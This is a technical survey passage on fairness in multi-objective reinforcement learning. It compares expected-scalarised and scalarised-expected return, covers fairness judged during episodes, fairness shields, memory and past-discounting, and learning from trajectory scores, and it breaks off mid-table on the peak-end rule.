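Expected scalarised return: ESR = E[W(R)]

Scalarised expected return: SER = W(E[R])

ESR applies the welfare function to each trajectory's totals and averages the results, while SER applies it once to the average totals. The two are equal when the welfare function is a weighted sum, but they can differ greatly for other welfare functions.

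*Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning With Augmented States Requires Rewards After Deployment* (Vamplew and Foale, 2026) describes a two-step example with the minimum as the welfare function. The first step gives a reward of (4, 0) or (0, 4) with equal probability, whatever the agent does. In the second step, the agent chooses between the same two rewards. An agent that remembers the first reward can always choose the other one, so its totals are always (4, 4), and both its ESR and its SER are 4.

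An agent that chooses the second payment at random has four equally likely trajectories:

| First payment | Second payment | Totals | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| (4, 0) | (4, 0) | (8, 0) | 0 |
| (4, 0) | (0, 4) | (4, 4) | 4 |
| (0, 4) | (4, 0) | (4, 4) | 4 |
| (0, 4) | (0, 4) | (0, 8) | 0 |

Its ESR is (0 + 4 + 4 + 0)/4 = 2. Its average totals are (4, 4), so its SER is min(4, 4) = 4. Under SER, it is as good as the agent that remembers, although half of its runs leave one stakeholder with nothing.

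SER depends only on average totals, which follow from the policy's occupancy measure. The result of Laroche and colleagues therefore implies that a memoryless policy can match the SER of any policy with memory, though it may need to act at random. A memoryless policy that always yields (4, 0) in the second step has average totals of (6, 2) and an SER of only 2. Under ESR, randomness never helps, because a random policy's score is an average of the scores of the policies it mixes. But a policy may need memory to maximize ESR. In this example, no memoryless policy has an ESR above 2.

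For the minimum, the geometric mean and any other concave welfare function, SER is at least as high as ESR, so a high SER does not guarantee a high ESR.

*AETDICE* (Kim, Suh et al., 2026) shows that the criteria can also recommend different actions. Its example uses the Nash product and offers two lopsided actions and a balanced one. Totals of (9, 1), (1, 9) and (4, 4) reproduce the paper's figures. Tossing a coin between the lopsided actions gives average totals of (5, 5), whose product is 25, so this is the best policy under SER. But the product in each run is 9, so the balanced action, whose product is always 16, is best under ESR.

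They found the same pattern when they trained agents to drive a simulated taxi for two groups of passengers. Over 100 episodes, the ESR agent consistently served both groups in each episode, while the SER agent served only one group per episode, chosen at random. In one state where the first group had already had three deliveries, the ESR agent switched to the second group and the SER agent continued with the first. In a navigation task with three goals, the ESR agent's returns varied much less between runs than the SER agent's but were lower on average.

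### When each criterion fits

The right criterion depends on how people will use the policy. *A Survey of Multi-Objective Sequential Decision-Making* (2014) recommends SER when the same user runs a policy many times and the returns accumulate, and ESR when, for example, each patient has only one course of treatment. *It's a matter of timescale* (Mertens, Alegre and colleagues, 2026) adds the case of a company that processes large numbers of videos every day. SER suits this company because it cares about average power use and average delay.

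Repetition closes the gap in Vamplew and Foale's example. Suppose the stakeholders care about their average payment over several independent episodes, and the agent chooses the second payment at random. The expected minimum of these averages is 2 after one episode, 3.3 after ten and 3.8 after a hundred, and it approaches the SER of 4 as the number of episodes grows.

This argument assumes that the same stakeholders are present in every episode. A taxi that serves one randomly chosen district each day may treat residents equally over a year, but this long-run equality does not help a visitor who needs a ride today.

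Sometimes neither criterion is right because the harm occurs within a single step. Mertens and colleagues give the example of a car that hits things. The risk of injury rises steeply with the force of an impact, and many light bumps do less harm than one hard crash. A designer can apply the nonlinear function to each step's reward before adding up the results, so the reward is still an ordinary per-transition reward.

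A single problem can also involve several timescales. In another of their examples, an employer assigns three workers to three tasks that expose them to a toxic substance. Harm rises steeply around a dose of 25 in a day and again around 400 in a month. The most skilled worker receives about 17.5 a day on the most toxic task, below the daily danger level, but 30 days of it brings the dose to 525, well above the monthly one. The next most skilled worker would receive about 28 a day, so sharing the task with them creates a daily risk. Average exposure over many months also matters. Mertens and colleagues argue that a responsible employer has to consider all these effects together, and that existing methods optimise for only one timescale at a time.

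Researchers also disagree about which criterion counts as fair. *Welfare and Fairness in Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning* (2022) argues for ESR because a policy can score well under SER even if it is unfair in every episode. *Inference-Time Policy Alignment for Fair Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues that expected welfare can't guarantee fair treatment and that designers must optimise the welfare of expected returns, which is SER. Both objections are correct because the two criteria measure different kinds of fairness.

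### A fair chance at something indivisible

Suppose an agent has one item to give away and two people want it equally. It can give the item to Ann, for totals of (1, 0), or toss a coin, which leads to (1, 0) or (0, 1) with equal probability. With the minimum as the welfare function:

| Policy | ESR | SER |
|---|---|---|
| Give it to Ann | min(1, 0) = 0 | min(1, 0) = 0 |
| Toss a coin | ½ × 0 + ½ × 0 = 0 | min(0.5, 0.5) = 0.5 |

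Under ESR, the coin toss and the fixed gift are equally good. This holds for any welfare function that gives (1, 0) and (0, 1) the same score, because the average of two equal scores is that same score. The coin toss is fairer because of the chances it gives people, and those chances are not a property of any single trajectory.

Diamond (1967), in *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparison of Utility*, used this kind of case against Harsanyi's argument for adding up utilities. The independence axiom rules out preferring the toss, as with the mother and her one sweet, but Diamond thought society should prefer it because it gives both people a fair chance. Bradley and Stefánsson (2023), in *Fairness and risk attitudes*, apply the argument to a single donated kidney and two patients with equal claims to it. They point out that no theory can favour a lottery if it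 values each outcome without regard to its chances and then combines those values.

A common reply, which Bradley and Stefánsson attribute to John Broome, is to describe the outcomes more fully, as a trajectory score does when the record includes the coin toss. They accept that outcomes need careful description, but object that this alone doesn't settle how to redescribe them, or whether this can be done without contradiction.

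Harsanyi instead objected that if tossing a coin is best before the toss, it should still be best after Ann has won, so society would keep tossing and never hand over the item. Epstein and Segal (1992), in *Quadratic Social Welfare Functions*, reply that this happens only if the planner forgets the first toss, because Ann and Bob no longer have equal claims once Ann has won fairly.

In their example, two people share one indivisible unit of health, worth 10 to whoever gets it, and two units of money. One unit of money is worth 2 to its owner, and two are worth 3. The planner maximises the product of the two people's expected utilities, which is a form of SER. The best plan is to toss a coin for the health and give each person one unit of money. Each then expects a utility of (12 + 2)/2 = 7, so the product is 49.

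Suppose Ann wins the health. A planner who forgets the toss compares 12 × 2 = 24 for dividing the money equally with 10 × 3 = 30 for giving it all to Bob, and abandons the original plan. But if the loser always got all the money, each person would have expected only 6.5 at the start, for a product of 42.25. To stay consistent, Epstein and Segal's planner has to remember what could have happened as well as what did, and change the welfare function after the toss to give less weight to anyone who would have done well if the toss had gone the other way. Like Pitis's shifting weights, this keeps the original plan optimal.

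Harsanyi also asked why an official lottery should be any fairer than the natural lottery that decides people's genes and circumstances. Epstein and Segal answer that their theory requires a lottery only if the options are still equally good after taking earlier lotteries into account. But the theory doesn't specify how far back to count earlier lotteries, so it can't settle whether the luck of birth already counts as a fair draw.

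Lotteries also prevent partiality, which is a reason to use them that doesn't depend on the value of chances. After a shipwreck in 1841, a seaman named Holmes helped force passengers out of an overloaded longboat. The judge at his trial thought the victims should have been chosen by lot, partly for this reason. Even someone who cares only about outcomes can accept this argument, since a person who picks the victims may pick them for bad reasons.

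Lotteries can also harm patients who dislike risk. Bradley and Stefánsson consider patients who dislike it so much that a half chance of a kidney is worth only a quarter as much as the kidney. Two half chances are then worth half as much as the kidney, so a planner who adds up these values would give the kidney to one patient outright. If all patients feel the same about risk, the planner should prefer the lottery only if its dislike of inequality is stronger than their dislike of risk. Fleurbaey (2006), in *Assessing risky social decisions*, defends judging outcomes after the fact, by averaging each outcome's "equal-equivalent", the amount that would be just as good if everybody had it. When utility is the minimum of the stakeholders' totals, the equal-equivalent is the lowest total. Fleurbaey also examines how this approach could account for fair chances.

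A method can be fair in both its chances and its outcomes. Suppose an agent hands out three identical goods to two people. Giving each good to a random person makes their expected shares equal, but one person gets everything a quarter of the time. If the agent instead tosses a coin to decide who gets two goods and who gets one, the expected shares are still equal and the actual shares differ by only one good. *Randomized Online Fair Division* (2026) shows that when goods arrive one at a time in an order fixed beforehand, if a random method has a fairness guarantee that holds in every outcome, some method without randomness has it too. *Ex-ante versus Ex-post* (2026) describes a line of research on "best of both worlds" methods, which combine exact fairness of chances with a weaker guarantee for outcomes.

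Kim and colleagues combine ESR and SER in a reinforcement learning objective that applies one function to each trajectory's totals, averages the results, and applies another function to the averages. A parameter can be set to give either ESR or SER. In the taxi task, moving this parameter from the ESR setting towards the SER setting gradually replaced balanced episodes with one-sided ones.

### Planning with accumulated rewards

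Under ESR, an agent needs to remember the stakeholders' totals so far, but not the order or time of the payments. Peng and colleagues prove that the current state s, the accumulated rewards R and the number of steps left t contain everything the agent needs to act optimally. Their extended Bellman equation is:

V(s, R, t) = max over a of Σ P(s′|s,a) V(s′, R + γ^(T−t) r(s,a), t − 1)

V(s, R, 0) = W(R)

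Here r(s,a) is the vector reward and T is the total number of steps, so T − t is the number already taken. Each reward goes into the running totals, and the agent applies the welfare function when no steps remain. The equation therefore has no separate reward term, unlike the ordinary Bellman equation.

In the taxi example, suppose the taxi is in A after one ride there, with two steps left. If it gives another ride in A, the totals become (2, 0) with one step left, which is too late to serve B, so the value is 0. If it drives to B, it can give a ride there in the last step, so the totals become (1, 1) and the value is 1. Under the equation, the best action is therefore to drive to B. At the start, when the totals are (0, 0), the best action is to give a ride in A.

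Kim and colleagues use the same memory but reward the agent after every step with the change in welfare. As in Bowling and colleagues' construction, these changes add up to the trajectory's score. Designers can use existing algorithms that learn from fixed datasets. However, the data must cover the accumulated rewards as well as the ordinary states, so a narrow dataset limits what the agent can achieve.

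With discounting, the totals can take a huge number of values. RAVI, an algorithm by Peng and colleagues, rounds each total down to a multiple of a step size α and then works backwards from the end of the episode. They prove that, for any margin of error, a small enough α gives a policy whose expected welfare is within that margin of the best possible. The proof requires a smooth welfare function, because otherwise a tiny rounding error could greatly change the result. It also requires that a given action in a given state always gives the same reward, although the next state may be random.

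RAVI's running time grows in proportion to |S|²|A|(T/α)^d, where |S| and |A| are the numbers of states and actions and d is the number of stakeholders. This is much faster than considering every possible history, but the running time still grows exponentially with the number of stakeholders. With T = 100 steps and α = 1, (T/α)^d is 10⁴ for two stakeholders and 10¹⁰ for five.

Peng and colleagues tested RAVI on a taxi task with a 15 × 15 grid, 100 steps and two to five groups of passengers. They compared it with four other methods. The table shows the average results for RAVI and for the best of the others:

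| Groups | Geometric mean: RAVI | Geometric mean: best other | Minimum: RAVI | Minimum: best other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 7.56 | 6.41 | 3.00 | 4.07 |
| 3 | 5.00 | 3.46 | 2.00 | 2.03 |
| 4 | 2.19 | 1.60 | 1.70 | 0.63 |
| 5 | 2.31 | 1.18 | 1.70 | 0.00 |

A method that maximised an equally weighted sum scored zero throughout this table, because it always left at least one group unserved. RAVI's advantage was clearest with four or five groups. With two or three groups, simple methods that serve each group in turn for a fixed time had a higher average minimum. An optimal policy would score at least as high as these methods, so RAVI's approximation must have lowered its score here. The experiments used a much larger α than the guarantee requires. The environments were also deterministic, so the results don't show how well RAVI performs in stochastic ones.

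### Rewards after training ends

Vamplew and Foale point out that an agent whose policy depends on accumulated rewards must keep observing rewards even after it has stopped learning, because it needs them to determine its augmented state. An ordinary agent needs rewards only while it is learning. After training, its policy depends only on the state, so the designer can remove whatever was measuring the rewards.

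Tracking accumulated reward is easy in a video game or in online trading, where the rewards are already digital. It is harder for robots that fold clothes or open doors, because training them can require thermal cameras, motion-capture equipment and accelerometers that a home won't have. An agent trained in a simulator may have learned from internal variables that aren't measured in the real world. The agent may not need to track accumulated reward separately if every route to a state gives the same total, as in an environment without chance.

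Vamplew and Foale suggest training a reward model to predict the reward for each transition and using its predictions after deployment. To show the drawback, they extend their two-step example with a choice at the start. The agent can gamble, receiving a first reward of (4, 0) or (0, 4) by chance, or take a safe route that always ends with totals of (3, 3). If the agent can see the true rewards, it should gamble and then balance the totals, for an ESR of 4.

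A reward model can only learn the average of the gamble's first payment, which is (2, 2). If the agent keeps its old policy, it still gambles but no longer observes which stakeholder is behind, so it chooses the wrong second payment half the time and its ESR falls to 2. If the designer retrains it for these conditions, it takes the safe route and gets an ESR of 3, the best achievable without the true rewards. SER does not fall in the same way, because gambling and then choosing the second payment at random still has an SER of 4.

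Vamplew and Foale therefore recommend training the agent on the model's predictions from the start if the true rewards won't be available later. This works in their example because the predictions don't make the gamble look better than it is. Adding (4, 0) to the predicted (2, 2) gives (6, 2), with a minimum of 2. But if the gamble's second step always gave (2, 2), the predicted totals would be (4, 4), while the true ones would be (6, 2) or (2, 6). An agent trained on the predictions would expect a minimum of 4 from the gamble, choose it over the safe route, and get 2 instead of 3.

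A designer can avoid this mistake by scoring each training episode with the true rewards while showing the agent only the predicted totals. Vamplew and Foale mention a related direction for future research, in which the value estimates used in training draw on information the deployed agent won't have.

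## Fairness judged during the process

The criteria in the previous section judge only the totals that stakeholders have received by the end of an episode. In *Remembering to Be Fair*, Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues (2024) argue that fairness often matters during the episode too. They compare two plans for sending 80,000 vaccine doses to two countries over four months. The first plan sends 20,000 doses a month to country A for two months, then 20,000 a month to country B. The second sends 10,000 a month to each.

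| Month | First plan: doses so far (A / B) | Gap | Second plan: doses so far (A / B) | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20,000 / 0 | 20,000 | 10,000 / 10,000 | 0 |
| 2 | 40,000 / 0 | 40,000 | 20,000 / 20,000 | 0 |
| 3 | 40,000 / 20,000 | 20,000 | 30,000 / 30,000 | 0 |
| 4 | 40,000 / 40,000 | 0 | 40,000 / 40,000 | 0 |

If two vaccine plans give each country the same total, any score based on final totals rates them equally, even if the first plan leaves country B without any vaccine for two months. COVAX, the international programme that distributed Covid vaccines, aimed for participating countries to progress at the same rate, and its allocation algorithm took past allocations into account.

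### Choosing the moments to judge

Alamdari and colleagues build a fairness score for a trajectory from these parts:

- The status function U takes the history so far and returns one number per stakeholder, such as the doses each country has received.
- The filter B picks the moments at which to judge fairness.
- The extended aggregation function W_ex turns the statuses at those moments into a single score.

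If the filter picks the moments t₁ to t_k, the score of a trajectory τ is

W_ex(U(τ_t₁), U(τ_t₂), …, U(τ_t_k))

where τ_t is the prefix of the trajectory after t steps. Different choices of moments give different kinds of fairness:

- Long-term fairness depends only on the status at the end.
- Periodic fairness depends on the status at regular intervals, such as every month.
- Anytime fairness depends on the status after every step.
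- Bounded fairness depends on the status whenever some condition holds, such as the delivery of another million doses.

Suppose the score adds up the doses of whichever country has fewer at each check. If the only check comes at the end, both plans score 40,000. With monthly checks, the first plan scores 0 + 0 + 20,000 + 40,000 = 60,000 and the second scores 100,000. With checks every two months, they score 40,000 and 60,000. A policy's score is the average score of its trajectories, as under ESR.

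Frequent fairness checks can make a good score impossible. In *Pluralistic Alignment Over Time*, Klassen, Alamdari and McIlraith (2024) imagine an assistant that books restaurants for five friends with different tastes. Each check counts how many times each friend has had their preferred food, and the score is the product of the counts from all checks. If each restaurant suits only one friend, four friends have a count of zero after the first dinner, so checking after every dinner makes the score zero whatever the assistant does. Klassen and colleagues instead check after every ten dinners, which leaves time for everyone to have two turns.

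Fair-division researchers have found similar limits for goods that arrive one at a time. *Temporal Fair Division of Indivisible Items* (2024) requires an allocation to be "envy-free up to one item" after every round, meaning that if one person envies another's share, removing a single item from that share would end the envy. Goldberg, Robinson and Teh (2026), in *Minimizing Cumulative Envy in Allocating a Sequence of Items*, explain that an allocator who knows all future goods can always achieve this for two people, but not always for three or more. Cookson, Ebadian and Shah (2024), in *Temporal Fair Division*, study fairness both within each day and over time. For two people, they can guarantee a form of envy-freeness up to one good on each day and for everything allocated up to that day. In general, they guarantee it on each day, but only the weaker property of proportionality up to one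 good for the whole period.

Goldberg and colleagues replace the all-or-nothing requirement with the sum of the largest envy between any two people after each round. One of their examples shows how far this sum can diverge from long-term fairness. Suppose 100 goods worth 0.99 each arrive, followed by one worth 100, and Ann and Bob value everything alike. If Ann gets all the small goods and Bob gets the large one, the final gap is only 1, but the sum is about 5,000. If they take turns with the small goods, the sum is only 149.5, but the final gap is 100. The better choice depends on what happens afterwards. If Ann and Bob will live with their final shares for years, the sum gives the final gap too little weight because it counts that gap for only one round.

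### Keeping track of who was behind

A natural way to build the score is to apply a welfare function W at each moment and then combine the results over time, for instance by averaging them or taking the lowest. Alamdari and colleagues call this "timepoint-first" aggregation. Because it reduces each moment to a single number, it doesn't record who was behind.

Suppose Ann and Bob share four doughnuts that arrive one at a time. If the order is Ann, Bob, Ann, Bob, then Ann's lead after each doughnut is 1, 0, 1, 0. If the order is Ann, Bob, Bob, Ann, her lead is 1, 0, −1, 0. Any welfare function that treats the two people alike gives both orders the same value at every moment, so every timepoint-first score rates the two orders equally. But Bob waits both times in the first order, while each person waits once in the second.

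Alamdari and colleagues capture this difference by comparing each person's status with the average at every moment and adding up the differences. Under the first order, Ann's sum is 0.5 + 0 + 0.5 + 0 = 1 and Bob's is −1. Under the second, both sums are 0. If the score is minus the sum of the squares of these sums, the first order scores −2 and the second scores 0. In the vaccine example, the first plan puts country A ahead of the average by 10,000, 20,000, 10,000 and 0 doses, so its sum is 40,000 and country B's is −40,000.

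This score also misses some unfairness, because opposite wrongs cancel. A process that leaves Ann far behind for a year and then Bob equally far behind for a year gets a perfect score. A designer who objects to both years would have to combine the score with a penalty on the gap at each moment.

Klassen and colleagues' product over all friends and all checks is also timepoint-first, because multiplying the products from each check gives the same result. They mention that one could instead combine each stakeholder's statuses over time and then compare stakeholders. In the doughnut example, adding up each friend's statuses gives Ann 6 and Bob 4 under the first order, and 5 each under the second.

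### Fair periods in an unfair history

Alamdari and colleagues define periodic fairness over everything that has happened since the start. Judging each period separately can give a very different result. *Fairness Shields* (Cano, Henzinger and colleagues, 2024) shows this for demographic parity, a fairness measure that compares the acceptance rates of two groups. Suppose a company's first ten applicants include one from group A and nine from group B, and it rejects them all. The next ten include nine from A and one from B, and it accepts them all. The two groups' acceptance rates are equal in each period, but over both periods the company has accepted 9 of 10 applicants from A and 1 of 10 from B.

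One remedy for biased histories is a "shield", a program that monitors another system's decisions and overrides some of them. It keeps the gap between groups below a chosen limit at the end of a fixed period, with as little expected interference as possible. A fairness score averaged over trajectories can't guarantee this, since a policy that is fair on average may still produce some very unfair runs. In tests on four standard datasets, classifiers with a shield never exceeded the limit. Without one, they exceeded it in 44% of cases for demographic parity and 65% for equal opportunity, which compares acceptance rates among qualified people only. The overrides usually reduced accuracy only slightly, but in some equal-opportunity tests they reduced it by more than 50 percentage points.

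In tests with repeated checks, using the same shield afresh in each period kept the cumulative gap in demographic parity within the limit in 96% of runs, while recomputing the shield from the full history did so in all of them. Recomputing requires more computation while the system is running, but it can correct for earlier bias.

*Towards Responsible AI* (2025) points out that a process can pass every periodic check and still remain slightly unfair forever, because a gap that stays below the limit need not shrink towards zero. Cano, Henzinger and Kueffner (2026), in *Energy Shields for Fairness*, therefore set separate short-run and long-run targets. In their example, two companies have bid equally for advertising space. Each should get half of the slots in the long run, but any share between 40% and 60% is tolerable along the way. Suppose the underlying system picks company A 65% of the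 time. A shield that overrides decisions only when A's share is about to leave the tolerated range does not bring the share down to half. An "energy shield" instead overrides decisions at random, with a probability that rises as the share moves away from a set point. If the designer knows the system's bias, this shield can bring the share to exactly half by overriding 15% of decisions in the long run. The tradeoff is that it keeps the share within the short-run range only with high probability.

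An auditor cannot check the long-run target from a record alone. Cano, Henzinger and Kueffner note in *Algorithmic Fairness* (2025) that without assumptions about how a process behaves, any finite record is compatible with very different long-run averages. For example, a system that has always chosen company A might choose B from tomorrow on.

### How much memory fairness needs

As with nonlinear welfare functions, the agent may need memory to know how each stakeholder is doing. Alamdari and colleagues ask when adding finite memory to the state is enough to determine every stakeholder's status.

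A finite memory suffices exactly when the status function is "value-regular", meaning that it has only finitely many possible values and that, for each value, a finite automaton can recognise the histories that lead to it. If such automata exist, the memory can run all of them in parallel. At any moment exactly one of them accepts the history, which identifies the current status. Conversely, if a finite memory suffices, the environment's state and the memory together already form a finite automaton.

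"Who got the last doughnut" is value-regular, because the memory only has to store a name. The number of doughnuts each person has received isn't value-regular, because it can grow without limit. A status that records only whether everyone has received the same number has two possible values, but it isn't value-regular either, for the same reason that no reward machine can match deliveries to an unlimited number of orders.

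A finite memory is again enough when episodes have a fixed length. With 24 doughnuts and three children, for example, it has to distinguish only 2,925 combinations of the children's totals.

To choose the best action, the agent may need to remember more than the statuses, depending on how the score combines them. If the score is a discounted sum of W(U) over all steps, W(U) can serve as an ordinary reward in the augmented state. If fairness counts only at some moments, the memory must also track when those moments occur. For weekly checks, a counter of the days since the last check is enough, and the reward is W(U) on the day of the check and 0 on other days. For the score that adds up each person's distance from the average, the agent would also need to remember those running sums.

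### Learning from imagined histories

To speed up learning with the larger state, Alamdari and colleagues' algorithm FairQCM replays experiences as if the agent's memory had held different totals. It adapts CRM, which replays each experience from every state of a reward machine.

Suppose two customers have received 3 and 1 doughnuts, and the agent gives the next one to the second customer. The reward is the sum of ln(1 + total) over the customers, which ranks outcomes by the product of the (1 + total) values. The new totals are (3, 2), so the reward is ln 4 + ln 3 = 2.48. FairQCM can also calculate that the same action at totals of (0, 4) would have led to (0, 5) and a reward of 1.79. If the agent later serves the first customer, FairQCM can calculate that this action at (0, 4) would have led to (1, 4) and a reward of 2.30. The agent can thus learn whom to serve at (0, 4) without having reached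 those totals.

The agent must choose the imagined memories before it sees the result of its action. If it imagined extra memories only after winning a lottery, for example, it would overestimate the chance of winning. With this precaution, the table-based version of FairQCM converges to an optimal policy under the usual conditions, as CRM does.

Alamdari and colleagues tested a neural-network version in a simulated doughnut shop with five customers. The shop bakes one doughnut per step for 100 steps, and each customer is at the counter 80% of the time. If the agent picks someone who is absent, the doughnut goes to waste and the reward for that step is 0. FairQCM remembered all five totals and replayed each experience with up to 32 other sets of totals. The researchers compared it with these alternatives:

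- "Full" remembers the same totals but doesn't imagine others.
- "Min" remembers only how far each customer is above the lowest total.
- "Reset" sets all the totals back to zero whenever they are equal.
- "RNN" uses a recurrent neural network that learns its own summary of the past.

FairQCM accumulated more welfare than all of these over 1,000 episodes, averaged across ten runs. The RNN did better than some of the hand-designed memories and learned more quickly not to waste doughnuts.

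The comparison with Full is the most informative, since both agents had the same memory. However, FairQCM trained on batches of 2,048 experiences and Full on batches of 64, so some of the gain may come from the extra computation. Min and Reset had a different disadvantage, because their memories don't contain enough information to predict the reward. Under Min, five customers with three doughnuts each look the same as five customers with none, but the next doughnut leads to a much higher reward in the first case.

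The second experiment simulated a bank that makes one loan per step for 40 steps. The four applicants were split evenly between groups A and B. At the start, members of group A had a 50% chance of repaying a loan and members of group B had a 90% chance. Repaying raised an applicant's chance of repaying the next loan by 10 percentage points, and defaulting lowered it by the same amount. At each step, the fairness reward was minus the gap between the numbers of loans the two groups had received. The bank also received a large penalty if it ended with a profit margin below 10%.

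Only the gap matters here, so FairQCM used the compact memory from Min. FairQCM again had the best fairness scores, ahead of Full, Min and RNN, and all four methods reached the profit target. The ranking was similar when credit scores changed by random amounts.

This experiment's measure of fairness also depends on the status function. The function counts loans, so a loan that ends in default and damages the applicant's credit counts as much as one that the applicant repays. The fairness reward compares only groups, so the bank could give all of group A's loans to one of its two members without penalty. *Fairness-Aware Reinforcement Learning (FAReL)* (2025), which tests agents on hiring and fraud detection, finds that fairness between groups doesn't necessarily imply fairness between individuals, or the reverse.

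### When the totals keep growing

The doughnut shop's five customers can have about 97 million different combinations of totals within 100 steps. Kumar and Yeoh (2025), in *Past-Discounting is Key for Learning Markovian Fairness with Long Horizons*, argue that memories of this kind, which they call perfect recall, make learning impractical in long tasks because the totals keep growing. They propose a memory that gradually forgets. If u_t is what a stakeholder receives at step t, the stakeholder's entry in the memory is

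Z_t = γ_p Z_{t−1} + u_t

Here γ_p is a discount factor for the past. At γ_p = 1 the agent remembers everything, and at γ_p = 0 it remembers only the latest step. This is similar to Pitis's historical discounting, but it discounts the record of what people received rather than the influence of their past preferences.

If a stakeholder can receive at most u_max per step, the memory can never exceed

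u_max (1 + γ_p + γ_p² + …) = u_max / (1 − γ_p)

however long the task lasts. The half-life, the number of steps after which a past payment has lost half its weight, is

t_½ = ln(1/2) / ln(γ_p)

Kumar and Yeoh also use 1/(1 − γ_p) as a rough measure of how many recent steps the memory covers:

| γ_p | Half-life (steps) | Effective window (steps) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 6.6 | 10 |
| 0.99 | 69 | 100 |
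| 0.999 | 693 | 1,000 |

A bounded memory can still be enormous. Suppose payments are at most 1 and the agent rounds each entry to the nearest 0.1. After 10,000 steps, perfect recall needs about 100,000 levels per stakeholder, while forgetting with γ_p = 0.99 needs only 1,000. With ten stakeholders, that makes 10⁵⁰ combinations for perfect recall and 10³⁰ for forgetting, and no computer could store a table of either size. Forgetting stops the table from growing with the length of the task, but the table still grows exponentially with the number of stakeholders, as it does with RAVI. Perfect recall can be practical when there are few totals to track. Cano and colleagues' fairness shields for demographic parity need only four counters, and computing a shield for 100 decisions took about a second.

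Kumar and Yeoh tested their proposal with ten recipients and two resources to hand out at each step. A resource's value varied randomly between 0 and 1 for most recipients, but was always between 0.8 and 1 for two advantaged recipients. An agent that maximised only total value would nearly always choose those two. The reward gave a weight of 0.1 to the value of the current allocation and 0.9 to the change in welfare, which the agent calculated from its own memory. Welfare was either the lowest entry in the memory or the Nash product. They trained each agent for 1 million steps, in episodes of 100 to 10,000 steps, and repeated every experiment ten times.

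With perfect recall, the agent learned to allocate fairly in episodes of up to about 500 steps. It did worse in longer episodes, and at 10,000 steps it was no fairer than an agent with no memory. Agents that discounted the past still learned fair policies at that length. The best discount factor depended on the welfare function. A γ_p of 0.9 was enough for the Nash product, but the welfare function based on the lowest entry required 0.99, probably because most allocations don't change that entry and so give the agent little feedback. Experiments with average instead of total payments gave similar results. With a plain average, late decisions also barely affect the reward, because the ten-thousandth payment moves the average by only about a ten-thousandth of the difference between them.

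Kumar and Yeoh compared agents trained on different objectives by measuring inequality with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when everyone has the same amount. They calculated it from each recipient's true total over the whole episode, without discounting. The forgetful agents therefore did better on a measure that matches the perfect-recall agent's objective more closely than their own. This makes the result more convincing, but it also means that the perfect-recall agent did worse because it didn't learn well enough. An agent that could learn perfectly would have no reason to forget if the aim were equal totals at the end.

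The training curves support this reading, since in some cases the weaker methods were still catching up when training stopped. Kumar and Yeoh describe perfect recall as intractable over long horizons, but their experiment shows only that it learns much more slowly. The Gini coefficients measure only long-term fairness. They don't show whether any of the agents left some recipients far behind during the episode, which was Alamdari and colleagues' original concern.

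Alamdari and colleagues' Min memory, which subtracts the lowest total from every total, might also work as a less drastic remedy. When welfare is the lowest total, its change at each step depends only on the differences between the totals, so this memory would lose no information about the reward. These differences stay small as long as the agent treats people fairly. Kumar and Yeoh didn't test this memory. They cite a control theory theorem which implies that any memory with a fixed linear update rule must forget to stay bounded, but the theorem doesn't cover Min memory, because subtracting the lowest total isn't linear.

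Neither team's experiments seem to have been independently replicated, and newer work hasn't consistently adopted forgetting. *Inference-Time Policy Alignment for Fair Reinforcement Learning* makes a trained agent fairer by adjusting its action probabilities with a second network, which receives the undiscounted running total of each stakeholder's rewards. Like Vamplew and Foale's agents, the adjusted agent needs to observe those rewards after deployment.

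### What forgetting costs and what it spares

Forgetting also changes what the agent counts as fair. Torres, Zehtabi and colleagues had already proposed discounting past unfairness in planning problems without reinforcement learning, in *Temporal Fairness in Decision Making Problems* (2024). In their example, one lecturer has taught 8.5 courses over four semesters and another has taught 3.5. If the university splits the work equally from now on, the first lecturer will always have taught five more courses. But a fairness measure that discounts the past still rises to 0.99 out of 1, after 2 semesters with a discount factor of 0.25, 5 with 0.5 and 26 with 0.9. A planner that gives past semesters full weight would instead close the gap by assigning the second lecturer all three courses in the next semester and most of them in the one after.

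Kumar and Yeoh defend forgetting partly on psychological grounds, citing evidence that people care less about distant events and are more willing to forgive old wrongs. That evidence may explain why a forgetful system would seem fair to many people, but it doesn't show that a designer is entitled to forgive on behalf of those who lost out. Kumar and Yeoh consider perfect recall especially relevant to long-term healthcare and education funding, where correcting historical disparities is crucial.

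Their best argument for forgetting is the case of a latecomer. Alice is the only participant for ten steps and receives something at each, and then Bob joins. Under perfect recall, an agent that maximises the lowest total gives Bob everything until he catches up, which may be unfair to Alice, since she took nothing from him. If each step provides one item of equal value to both, Bob gets the next ten. With γ_p = 0.9, Alice's remembered total is only 6.5 when Bob arrives and keeps shrinking, so Bob gets five items in a row before they start taking turns.

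The arithmetic is the same if Bob was there from the beginning and the agent wrongly ignored him. He gets back only half of what he missed, because the memory records what people received but not why. A discount factor that spares Alice when Bob arrives late therefore undercompensates Bob when he was ignored. A designer could treat the cases differently by setting a newcomer's total equal to Alice's on arrival and applying no discount after that. Someone would then have to decide who counts as a newcomer, which may be hard if Bob was absent because nobody had let him in.

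## Learning from scores given to whole trajectories

The fair agents in the last section learned from scores defined by formulas. Often nobody can write such a formula, but a person watching the agent can still tell how well it did. The learner then has only complete trajectories and their scores, and must infer a reward from them. The reward it can recover depends on how it assumes the evaluator arrived at each score.

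### Scores as hidden sums

The simplest assumption is that the evaluator gives each step a private reward and reports the total:

G(τ) = R(s₀,a₀) + R(s₁,a₁) + R(s₂,a₂) + …

The learner can then find the rewards by regression. Suppose a coffee robot scores 2 on a day with two deliveries and no spills, and 1 on a day with three deliveries and one spill. If nothing else affects the score, a delivery is worth 1 and a spill −2. But if every day in the data has one spill per delivery, regression can find only the combined reward for a delivery and a spill. That is enough to predict the scores of similar days, but not to determine whether a new robot should avoid spills.

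Many people find it easier to compare two trajectories than to score one. The usual model of such comparisons also adds up per-step rewards:

P(τ₁ preferred to τ₀) = exp(ΣR over τ₁) / [exp(ΣR over τ₁) + exp(ΣR over τ₀)]

If the totals are 3 and 2, the formula predicts that people choose the first trajectory 73% of the time. The learner adjusts R to make people's actual choices as probable as possible. Kim, Park and colleagues (2023) point out in *Preference Transformer* that most earlier work on learning from preferences assumed that rewards are Markovian and that people weight every step equally.

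One judgement this formula cannot fit is the peak-end rule, which the psychologist Daniel Kahneman made famous. It holds that people judge an experience mainly by its most intense moment and its end. Suppose a passenger rates the discomfort of a car ride as the average of the worst jolt and the last one:

| First jolt | Last jolt | Discomfort |
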